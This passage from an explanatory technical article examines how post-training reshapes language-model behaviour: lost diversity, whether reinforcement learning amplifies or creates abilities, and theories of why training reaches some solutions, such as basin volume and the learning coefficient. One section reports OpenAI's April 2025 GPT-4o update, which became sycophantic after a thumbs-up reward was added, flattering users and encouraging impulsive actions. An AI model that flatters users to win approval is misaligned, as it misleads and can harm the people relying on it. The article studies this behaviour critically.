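In a second test, the researchers counted how often five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in a pair. Across four datasets, the models did so 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The paper's text gives the advantage as 4 to 12 points, slightly more than its chart shows. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset, so the test does not measure human preferences alone.

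These results show that preferred answers tend to be more probable, but not that the preference is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer and better organised. If clear writing is also more probable under a base model, a sound preference for it would appear in the regression as typicality bias.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the formula and the measurement use different quantities. The formula raises the probability of the whole answer to a power, while the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for an answer of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the published formula gives an exponent of 6.7, but the per-token version gives 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens, which would hardly change a 90:10 split. The measured bias may be real but too weak to explain most of the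 lost variety in long answers.

Comparisons between training stages point to preference training as an important cause of lost diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* measured the diversity of answers from Tulu 3, a family of models with published checkpoints after each stage. The diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity between answers. With an ordinary prompt, it fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports a similar finding by Liu, in which diversity held up under supervised fine-tuning and fell under DPO. After alignment, all of a model's answers to a question had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. However, that benchmark tests common misconceptions, and it isn't a defect for a model's answers to agree when they are true.

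The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is less consistent. Tulu's diversity had already dropped at that stage, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently raise or lower diversity. It could bring a model's diversity closer to that of the target data whether the model started out more varied or less. We would expect this from a method that copies the proportions in its examples, since the result depends on how varied those examples are.

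Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters. This could strengthen the effect if training also increased the judges' preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it judges. So a judge's preference for such text probably does not come mostly from post-training.

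### Similar answers from different models

Loss of variety within one model does not explain why different models give the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* measured both effects by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. A separate model turned every answer into a vector, and the similarity of two answers was the cosine between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

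These figures are less striking against a better baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains. It is unknown how much of this effect is specific to language models, because neither group collected a matching set of human answers.

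Sharpening the prior can make models agree in this way only if they already share a favourite answer. Suppose two base models divide their answers between "river" and "thief" 60:40 and 55:45. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power gives about 84:16 and 69:31, so both now usually say "river". A third model that started at 40:60 ends at 16:84, further from the other two. Sharpening alone would likewise move Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 further apart, because their base models had different favourites in the test by Fortier and colleagues.

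Agreement between models from different developers therefore requires some common influence, such as overlapping web text, similar raters, or training on one another's output. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests shared data pipelines and contamination by synthetic text as possible causes. It could not test either, because the developers of many of these models do not publish their training data.

Variety lost from a model's outputs in post-training sometimes remains in its weights. "Verbalized Sampling" describes a prompt of the same name that asks for several answers and their probabilities. The idea is that a model's most likely single joke about coffee is always the same, but its most likely set of five jokes has some variety. On the Tulu model after DPO, this prompt raised the diversity score from 5.3% to about 15%, two thirds of the base model's level.

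In a smaller test, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to name a US state and compared its answers with how often each state occurs as an answer in a large web corpus. The KL divergence between the two was 0.54 for ordinary requests and 0.14 when the model stated probabilities. The corpus is only a stand-in for OpenAI's undisclosed training data, and the researchers call the task a toy. But the result suggests that GPT-4.1 retained information about proportions that its ordinary answers no longer reflected.

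Verbalized sampling may not need to ask for probabilities to restore variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to list all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. The gap was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (92.4% against 89.3%). A list is enough to bring out rare answers, but it cannot reproduce proportions if each answer appears only once.

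### Does reinforcement learning amplify or create?

The formula for the optimum multiplies the old probabilities, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. Language models give almost every sequence some tiny probability, so what reinforcement learning can add is a practical question. Some researchers think it mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, while others think it can teach a model to do things it could not do before.

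Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason to expect amplification even without a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning models had lost much less of their ability on unrelated benchmarks.

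The best predictor the researchers found of how much a model forgets was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. In a toy problem with images of digits, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it explained 71%.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. Either difference could keep this divergence small. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers and an offline method that uses wrong answers from another model. The first behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and the second like supervised fine-tuning, so the effect came from training on the model's own answers.

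An idealised calculation shows why. Sample from the model, keep only the correct answers, and train on those. Of all distributions that are always correct, the one this produces has the smallest KL divergence from the model. It is simply the old distribution with the wrong answers removed:

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y'\,\text{correct}}p(y')}\quad\text{for correct } y,\qquad q(y)=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

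If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 and every other answer is wrong, they end up at 2/3 and 1/3. Their ratio stays two to one, as it does under the KL penalty. This result is the limit of the earlier formula as β goes to zero with rewards of 0 and 1.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated training of this kind converges on the solution, among those the network can represent, that is closest to the model at the start of reinforcement learning. In their experiments, that starting model had already been through post-training, so the results do not show that the final model stayed close to the pretraining prior. They also do not show whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

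A common way to look for new abilities is the pass@k score, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. With N samples of which c are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If, after training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 rises to 80% and its pass@256 falls to 80%. The trained model is far more useful, but it solves no problem that the base model couldn't solve with enough samples.

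Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) report a similar trade-off in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as correct answers in mathematics, made models' output fit the reward better but reduced its diversity. It also concentrated the models' internal vectors in fewer directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning and DPO spread them over more. DPO made Tulu's output less diverse, however, so the spread of a model's internal vectors is evidently not a reliable guide to the diversity of its answers.

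However, even if post-training only amplifies steps that a base model already takes, the result can be what users would call a new ability. A long solution can be practically absent from a base model even when each of its steps is common. If a proof needs 30 steps and the model takes each one correctly half the time, it has about a one in a billion chance of completing the proof. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% raises that chance to 74%.

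Training can reach such solutions gradually. Each round samples from the updated model, so answers that were too rare to be sampled at first may become common enough to earn a reward later. Because all prompts share one set of weights, training on problems that a model sometimes solves can also improve it on problems that it never solved. The formula for the optimum omits this transfer because it treats each prompt separately.

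A small KL divergence also doesn't rule out a large change in ability. If an answer had probability p before post-training, making it certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats. When p is one in a million, that minimum is 13.8 nats, or only 0.014 nats per token in a 1,000-token answer.

Convincing evidence that post-training creates new abilities, rather than amplifying existing ones, would be a set of problems that a trained model solves regularly and its base model fails in thousands of attempts. Even 1,000 failures in a row rule out only success rates above roughly 0.3%, and researchers would have to read the solutions, because a short numerical answer can be right by luck. The two views disagree mainly about difficult reasoning. For habits of style and opinion, amplification is the better default assumption, because the base model can usually produce the preferred answers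 already.

### A tendency that came from the reward

Changing the reward can produce a new tendency even when the prior stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, completed on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

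The GPT-4o update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's prior is 80% for a candid answer and 20% for a flattering one. The primary signal gives 1 to candour and 0 to flattery, and user ratings do the reverse. With weights of 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user ratings, and β = 0.25, flattery falls to about 5%. Swapping the weights while keeping the same prior raises flattery to about 55%.

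OpenAI describes its updates to GPT-4o as new post-training, so a difference between two versions is unlikely to come from pretraining. The prior still mattered because it made flattering answers available for the reward to strengthen. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Besides the new reward signal, the update included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the new reward signal and left everything else in place.

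OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they resembled the reward. In a trial before launch, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, as one would expect after training on users' approval. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

Evidence from inside a network also suggests that post-training can itself add opinions. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) splits the output of each layer of a post-trained model into what the base model's layer would have produced from the same input and a remainder due to fine-tuning. Increasing the remainder by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The researchers infer that the fine-tuning data expressed such beliefs strongly. This is plausible, but enlarging the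 remainder creates a model that training did not produce, and the researchers did not trace the effect to particular examples in the data.

### Where the formula fails

The formula describes the end point of training, and real runs usually stop well before it. Consider a simple model of the worked example, with one adjustable score for each of the three answers. The first gradient step changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.11. The score for B rises by 0.09 × 0.89 = 0.080, and the score for C rises by 0.01 × 1.89 = 0.019. B, the second-best answer, therefore gains about four times as fast as C, the best one. If the developer stops early, the model may have learned to say B, even at a value of β for which the optimum is mostly C.

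Equally rewarded answers do not keep their probability ratio during training either. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so the first step raises the scores of the correct answers by 0.06 and 0.03. The ratio between them grows even though both earn the same reward. A KL penalty would restore the ratio if training went on for long enough, but a run that stops early or has no penalty can lose variety even if the raters have no typicality bias.

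Errors in the reward are another problem, because the formula puts them in an exponent. At β = 0.25, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its odds by 55. If the reward in the example wrongly gave B two points, the same as C, the optimum would keep the prior's nine-to-one ratio between them, with about 90% B and 10% C. A larger β reduces the effect of reward errors, but it also keeps the model closer to the prior, including whatever was wrong with it.

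Finally, training can reward only the answers that the model produces. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a billion and a reward one point higher than every other answer. At β = 0.04, the exponential multiplies its odds by about 72 billion, and the formula gives it a probability of nearly 99%. But a run that samples ten million answers to that prompt has only a 1% chance of producing it. Unless training on other answers makes it more likely, its reward will probably have no effect.

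## Why training finds some solutions more easily than others

Post-training adjusts the probabilities a base model already has, and those probabilities depend on more than the training text. A network with billions of weights can fit the same text in many ways, and these fits can differ on anything the text leaves open. The solution prior describes which fits training tends to reach. One explanation is that some solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than others, so training is more likely to reach them.

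### Why small differences in width matter

Suppose someone picked weights at random until the network fit its training data. The chance of stopping in a given region would be proportional to the region's volume. In a network with one weight, a region that is 1% wider is 1% more likely. With more weights the widths multiply, so a region that is 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions has $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times the volume. With 31 million weights, the size of a very small language model, the ratio has about 134,000 digits.

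A few directions can also cancel such an advantage. If the wider region is half as wide in 15 other directions, its volume falls by a factor of 32,768, making it the smaller of the two. Measuring a few directions therefore tells us little about which region is larger.

Simple solutions probably occupy large volumes of weight space because they leave many weights free. If a network uses a rule that depends on only a tenth of its weights, the rest can vary widely without changing the output. If it has memorised thousands of separate answers, many more of its weights must stay near particular values. In Scherlis and Belrose's view, the architecture makes simple functions common among the possible weights, and the optimiser only has to lower the loss without strongly favouring one low-loss region over another.

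### Two versions of the volume hypothesis

Under the strong volume hypothesis, training samples its final weights from the Bayesian posterior, so the relative probability of solutions with equal loss depends only on their volume. One reason Scherlis and Belrose give for doubting this is the time such sampling would take. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent, does sample from the posterior in principle, but it would need an unrealistically long run to visit every region in the right proportion.

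The other reason is that gradient descent spreads its results wrongly inside a single basin. Take a loss with one steep and one shallow direction:

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac12\,(10\,w_1^2 + 0.1\,w_2^2)$$

If a loss basin has curvature 10 in a steep direction and 0.1 in a shallow one, the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior is ten times narrower in the steep direction. Gradient descent shrinks the distance to the minimum exponentially in each direction, at a rate equal to the curvature. If the weights start equally spread in both directions, after one unit of training time the spread has shrunk to $e^{-10}$ of its initial size in the steep direction and $e^{-0.1}$ in the shallow one. That makes it about 20,000 times narrower in the steep direction, and the ratio keeps growing. Equal noise in all directions would eventually bring the ratio back to ten, but the noise in real training is stronger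 in steep directions.

The weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, makes no claim about what happens inside a basin. It holds only that the chance of ending in a low-loss basin is proportional to the basin's volume, where volume means the probability of landing there when drawing starting weights at random. For two regions A and B with equally low loss, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds into two terms:

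$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the volume of a region, and $\bar f$ is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. Before training, $\bar f$ is 1 everywhere, so the second term is zero. Another version of the hypothesis requires only that the first term is still larger after training. If A has $e^{1000}$ times the volume of B, but training raises the density in B by a factor $e^{200}$ times larger than in A, then A is still $e^{800}$ times as likely as B.

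This version can be true even though gradient descent is not a Bayesian sampler. Whether it is true depends on the size of the second term, which Scherlis and Belrose did not measure. They also suspect that optimisers such as Adam weaken the preference for large volumes, because rescaling the step for each weight partly reverses the architecture's uneven assignment of weights to functions. If so, volume would predict less about language models, which developers usually train with such optimisers, than about networks trained with plain gradient descent.

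### Measuring the volume around a trained network

To estimate a volume, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights and move in a random direction u until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. A binary search finds this distance, r(u). For a network with n weights and k sampled directions, the simplest estimate is

$$\text{volume}\approx C_n\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(u_i)^n$$

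where $C_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

The estimate is right on average but almost always far too small. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the surface, so nearly every measured radius is about 1.4. This makes the volume estimate too small by a factor with about 850 digits. A few directions have radii large enough to correct the average, but they are too rare to appear in a sample.

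The remedy is to sample flat directions more often and then correct for the oversampling. Adam already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients, which can indicate which directions are flat with little extra computation. The chance that the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^m is still at most one in 10^m, so Scherlis and Belrose treat it as a lower bound on the volume.

For the language model Pythia 31M, the estimated probability that random starting weights would land within 0.01 nats of the trained model is 1 in 10^360,000,000. The chance that training would find such a model is different, because gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random. The probability represents the volume of a region of possible weights, and the negative logarithm of that volume measures how much information it takes to specify the network. For Pythia 31M, this is about 1.2 billion bits,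 or nearly 40 per weight. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so the figure probably overstates what the model has learned. This may be because the true volume is larger than the estimate, or because the trained weights lie far from typical starting values.

Comparisons are more useful than single figures. The estimated volume around Pythia 31M shrank throughout training, as expected for a model that is taking in information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They "poisoned" one by adding a term to its loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training data but did worse on new images. The estimated volume around it was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but became smaller at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.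 At the end of training it was smaller even when measured using only data on which the two networks behaved alike.

This links small volumes with overfitting, but it is only indirect evidence for the volume hypothesis. The poisoned network had to learn wrong answers as well as right ones, so it unsurprisingly needed more information. The researchers also had to change the loss to produce that network. A direct test would take two solutions that the same procedure can reach and count how often it reaches each.

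### How the amount of data matters

Chiang and colleagues came closer to such a test by replacing gradient descent with guessing. In their experiment, which Scherlis and Belrose cite, they drew random weights until a network fitted its training data. On very simple tasks, the guessed networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

Later results conflicted. In one set of experiments, randomly sampled networks with no training errors did poorly on new data, but estimates using a method from molecular dynamics supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two sets of results came from very different amounts of training data. They studied the range in between using binary networks, whose weights can take only two values, because they could estimate how many weight settings of such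 networks give each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume may therefore explain most of the generalisation when training data are plentiful, while gradient descent may also contribute when they are scarce.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) uses volume to explain why training on little data finds worse solutions. The paper compares networks trained on all, 10% and 1% of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. All three networks are at good minima of the loss on the smallest training set. Yet training on that set alone never finds solutions like those of the two networks trained on more data, which generalize better. The measured volumes suggest that these better solutions occupy too small a share of the possible weight settings for training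 to find them. With more data, many of the poor solutions no longer fit, so the good ones make up a larger share of those that remain.

Large volume favours solutions that are simple for the network, including wrong ones that the data have to rule out. A language model trains on a great deal of text about ordinary situations, but in unusual ones, such as an AI deciding how to design its successor, it may be more like the network with 1% of the digits. This is an analogy, since neither study tested language models.

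### Flatness and the rescaling objection

An older idea uses curvature in place of volume. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it, and researchers have suspected since the 1990s that networks at flat minima do better on new data. A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. A lower trace means a flatter minimum.

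Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, applied this idea to language models that fill in hidden words. They generated text from an artificial grammar so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained two models with 235 million weights each, one normally and one with an additional objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. Both came close to the lowest possible loss, at 3.204 and 3.206 respectively. A simple classifier fitted to each model's internal vectors identified symbols of the grammar correctly 55.7% of the time for the normal model and 50.2% for the other. The normal model was also flatter, with a trace of 8.0 compared with 19.3.

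In a later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) added models trained on novels. Leaving out dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting overfitting, did not change the validation loss of 1.85. But accuracy on RTE, a test of drawing inferences from text, fell from 62.9% to 60.2%, and the trace rose from 24.6 to 34.9. Accuracy recovered to 62.5% with an optimiser that favours flat minima, although the loss was slightly higher at 1.89.

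The group's explanation starts from noise. The next word is never fully predictable, so individual batches keep pushing the weights around even at a minimum. Picture a valley whose floor runs along x and whose walls have steepness h(x):

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,h(x)\,y^2$$

Noise keeps y away from zero, so y² has some average value s. The average slope along the floor is then ½h′(x)s, and gradient descent follows it towards the part of the valley where the walls are less steep. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate η. The drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², which is a million for η = 0.001. The drift comes from the path of training rather than from volume, so it would belong to the second term of Scherlis and Belrose's formula.

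However, curvature has a basic flaw as a measure of simplicity. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that a minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. Take a network that multiplies its input by b, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by a. For positive b, only the product ab affects the output. If the correct product is 1 and the loss is (ab − 1)², the trace of the Hessian at any solution is 2a² + 2b². This is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 0.1, b = 10, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

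Liu and colleagues reply that ordinary training rarely produces such lopsided networks, because the layers tend to stay balanced. This defence is fair when comparing networks trained in similar ways. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested image networks and the language model BERT using measures of sharpness designed to be unaffected by rescaling, and still found no good general correlation with performance on new data. Sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data outside the training distribution.

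Liu's group still showed that models with equal loss can learn different things. It is less clear that flatness explains the difference, since the models they compared also differed in size or training procedure. Their tests also measured how useful the models were for other tasks, not which tendencies they had.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure that smooth changes of coordinates do not affect. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most c above the minimum. As c shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

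$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance c divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the best loss.

For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights within tolerance c form a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. For the loss $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √c, and λ is ½. In general, λ is half the number of weights if every weight matters independently, and lower if some are redundant. The rescaled network has λ = ½ at both of its solutions because, at each one, the weights can move along the curve ab = 1 without changing the loss.

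Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network. Researchers usually estimate it by adding noise to gradient descent near the solution and recording how far the loss rises on average. If λ is low, much of the noise moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss, so the loss rises little. Different measures do not always agree. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent near half the number of weights, as if none were redundant. They suspect that this comes from using KL divergence in place of loss, or from the way their starting distribution limits the size of flat directions.

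### What complexity costs

In Bayesian inference with n training samples, weights whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum contribute little. The probability of a basin is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}$ times V(1/n), which is $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

The basin with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Free energy is the sum of two terms, one that is lower when the basin fits the data better and one that is higher when the basin is more complex. The fit term grows much faster with the number of training examples, n.

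Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but a λ that is 40 higher.

| Samples | B's gain from lower loss | B's cost from higher λ | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 368 | A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 461 | A |
| 527,000 | 527 | 527 | Equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 553 | B |

The simpler solution, A, is more probable until about 527,000 samples. The odds then shift suddenly because the numbers being compared are logarithms of odds. Another 5,000 samples, an increase of less than 1%, make B about 100 times as probable as A. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would move the crossing point.

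The same calculation applies to the earlier example of "river" and "thief", in which a balanced model lowered the loss by about 0.00002. Over the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, that adds up to 118 million nats if tokens are treated as independent samples. The balanced model would lose only if its λ were about four million higher, which is implausible for one phrase. If "Time is a" appeared only once per billion tokens, instead of once per ten thousand, the gain would be about 1,180 nats, and a λ higher by about 40 would cancel it. For an ideal Bayesian learner, simplicity would therefore mainly decide rare cases and cases the text doesn't cover. If a real model gets a common proportion wrong, incomplete training is a better explanation than simplicity.

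### Grokking as a move between basins

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but fails on new ones for a long time, then abruptly improves on them even though its training accuracy has hardly changed. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network learns to add two numbers, a and b, with the count returning to zero at a prime number p, like the hours on a clock.

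Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret this as a move from a memorising basin with higher λ to a generalising basin with lower λ. They trained small two-layer networks with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, using 100 seeds. The estimated λ rose and then fell, while accuracy on new examples climbed. Although the estimate used only training data, it reflected a change that training accuracy did not show. The trace of the Hessian behaved similarly during the transition, but afterwards it rose while λ continued to fall, so a network can evidently become simpler and sharper at the same time.

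The group also derived formulas for λ, but the evidence that it falls comes only from the measurement. For a generalising network with K hidden units, the reference value is K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896 in this experiment. For a memorising network, λ is at most pK/2, or 27,136. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed and counts only the second layer's weights. A generalising network that uses fewer distinct units would also have a lower λ than the reference value.

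The free energy formula also doesn't explain the delay. It describes what happens as the number of samples grows, but in grokking the data stay the same and only training time increases. Cullen and colleagues say so explicitly. In their account, λ ranks the basins, and training dynamics determine when, or whether, the network moves from one to another.

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) instead attribute grokking to a partial overlap between the weights with low loss on the training examples and those with low loss on the validation examples. Training can enter the first region outside the overlap and drift into the overlap later. The group also found low-loss paths between independently trained networks, which suggests that these networks lie in one connected region rather than in separate basins. The move that Cullen's group describes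 might then be a drift within that region.

To test their account, Tian and colleagues changed only how they split the examples between the training and test sets. Since a + b = b + a, most sums modulo 97 appear in two orders. A random split puts both orders in the same set for only about half of these pairs. When the researchers kept every pair together, grokking disappeared in all ten repetitions. It gradually returned as they lowered the share of pairs kept together towards 70%.

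This is good evidence that the data control whether grokking happens, because the network, optimiser and number of examples stayed the same. A random half of the examples contains about 75% of the pairs in at least one order, while the new division contains only 50%, so the network had less distinct information to learn from. The broader claim is harder to test. It is true almost by definition that there could be no delay if every set of weights that fitted the training data also fitted the validation data. The researchers did not measure the volume of either region and relied on indirect signs, such as how often training succeeded at different learning rates. Their result is compatible with a preference for low λ, provided the preference depends on the data.

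### Changing the data to change the solution

If the preferred solution depends on λ, and λ depends on the data, one could choose training data to favour a particular solution. Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this in *Patterning* with small transformers trained to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as (()()). The training set leaves out sequences like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network can therefore fit every training example either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the counts. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

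Wang and Murfet first estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change λ for networks of each kind. Correctly nested sequences with two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ for the nesting rule. Other sequences, with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, seemed to raise it for the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them to the training data does not directly favour either rule. They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten orders.

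| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

As planned, the first change raised λ for the nesting rule and left it almost unchanged for the counting rule, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second change also moved the networks in the intended direction, but not through the planned effect on λ. It lowered λ for both rules, though much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

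These results are closer to a direct test than the poisoned classifier, because they count how often one training procedure reaches each of two solutions. In both cases, the networks moved towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. But the added examples also changed the gradients from the first step. Sequences with two surplus brackets may teach a network to count brackets early, before training favours checking their order. The experiment cannot separate this from an effect of volume. Wang and Murfet also call the match between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior a hypothesis.

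Another experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters. Small transformers usually develop a circuit that continues repeated phrases: after "the cat" has appeared once, a later "the" makes "cat" more likely. Giving zero weight to the tokens most associated with this pattern almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them double or quadruple weight made it appear sooner. This shows control over an internal mechanism, but it is less surprising than the bracket result because removing examples of a pattern also removes most of the training signal for learning it.

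To apply the bracket method to a large model's habit, researchers would first need models with and without the habit to compare their values of λ. Wang and Murfet could take their networks from an earlier study that had trained many on the same brackets.

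## The shape of the loss around a pretrained model

A large language model usually comes from a single run, so researchers often study it by changing its weights and measuring what it can still do. They start from the trained weights θ, choose a direction δ, and record a benchmark score at

$$\theta + \alpha\,\delta$$

for increasing values of α. For a random direction, δ contains an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight, so α is the typical change to a single weight. The researcher can also pick the direction in which performance falls fastest, or the one that a fine-tuning run took.

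### Wide in most directions, steep in a few

Chen and colleagues tested chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, random noise of 0.0015 per weight left the mathematics score at 84% and the knowledge score at 76%. The coding score fell more gradually, from 88% without noise to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

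Larger models had wider basins. The 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model had no clear plateau, and the 32-billion version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. In Chen's account, pretraining creates a broad basin for basic language ability, and later training creates basins for particular skills near it, some of them much narrower. The basin for refusing harmful requests was as wide as the basic language basin in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral.

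The evidence for this sequence is indirect, because the group tested only chat models, not their base models. Basins were also wider for easier tasks, so a narrow basin for coding may reflect the difficulty of coding more than when the model learned it.

To find the worst direction, the group used gradient steps to make the model perform as badly as possible, keeping the total change the same length as the random noise. Every ability collapsed at the smallest change they plotted.

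Both results can be true of one model because random noise spreads its length over billions of directions. Near a minimum, a change in the weights raises the loss by about half the curvature in each direction times the squared distance moved in that direction. For a change of total length R in a network with n weights, this gives

$$\text{random: } \frac{R^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \qquad\qquad \text{steepest: } \frac{R^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

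where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction i. The random change depends on the average curvature and the worst change on the maximum. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in 1,000 directions and is flat in all the others. Noise of 0.003 per weight then has a total length of about 251 but moves only about 0.003 in any one direction, and it raises the loss by about 0.0045. A step of just 0.095 along one steep direction does the same damage.

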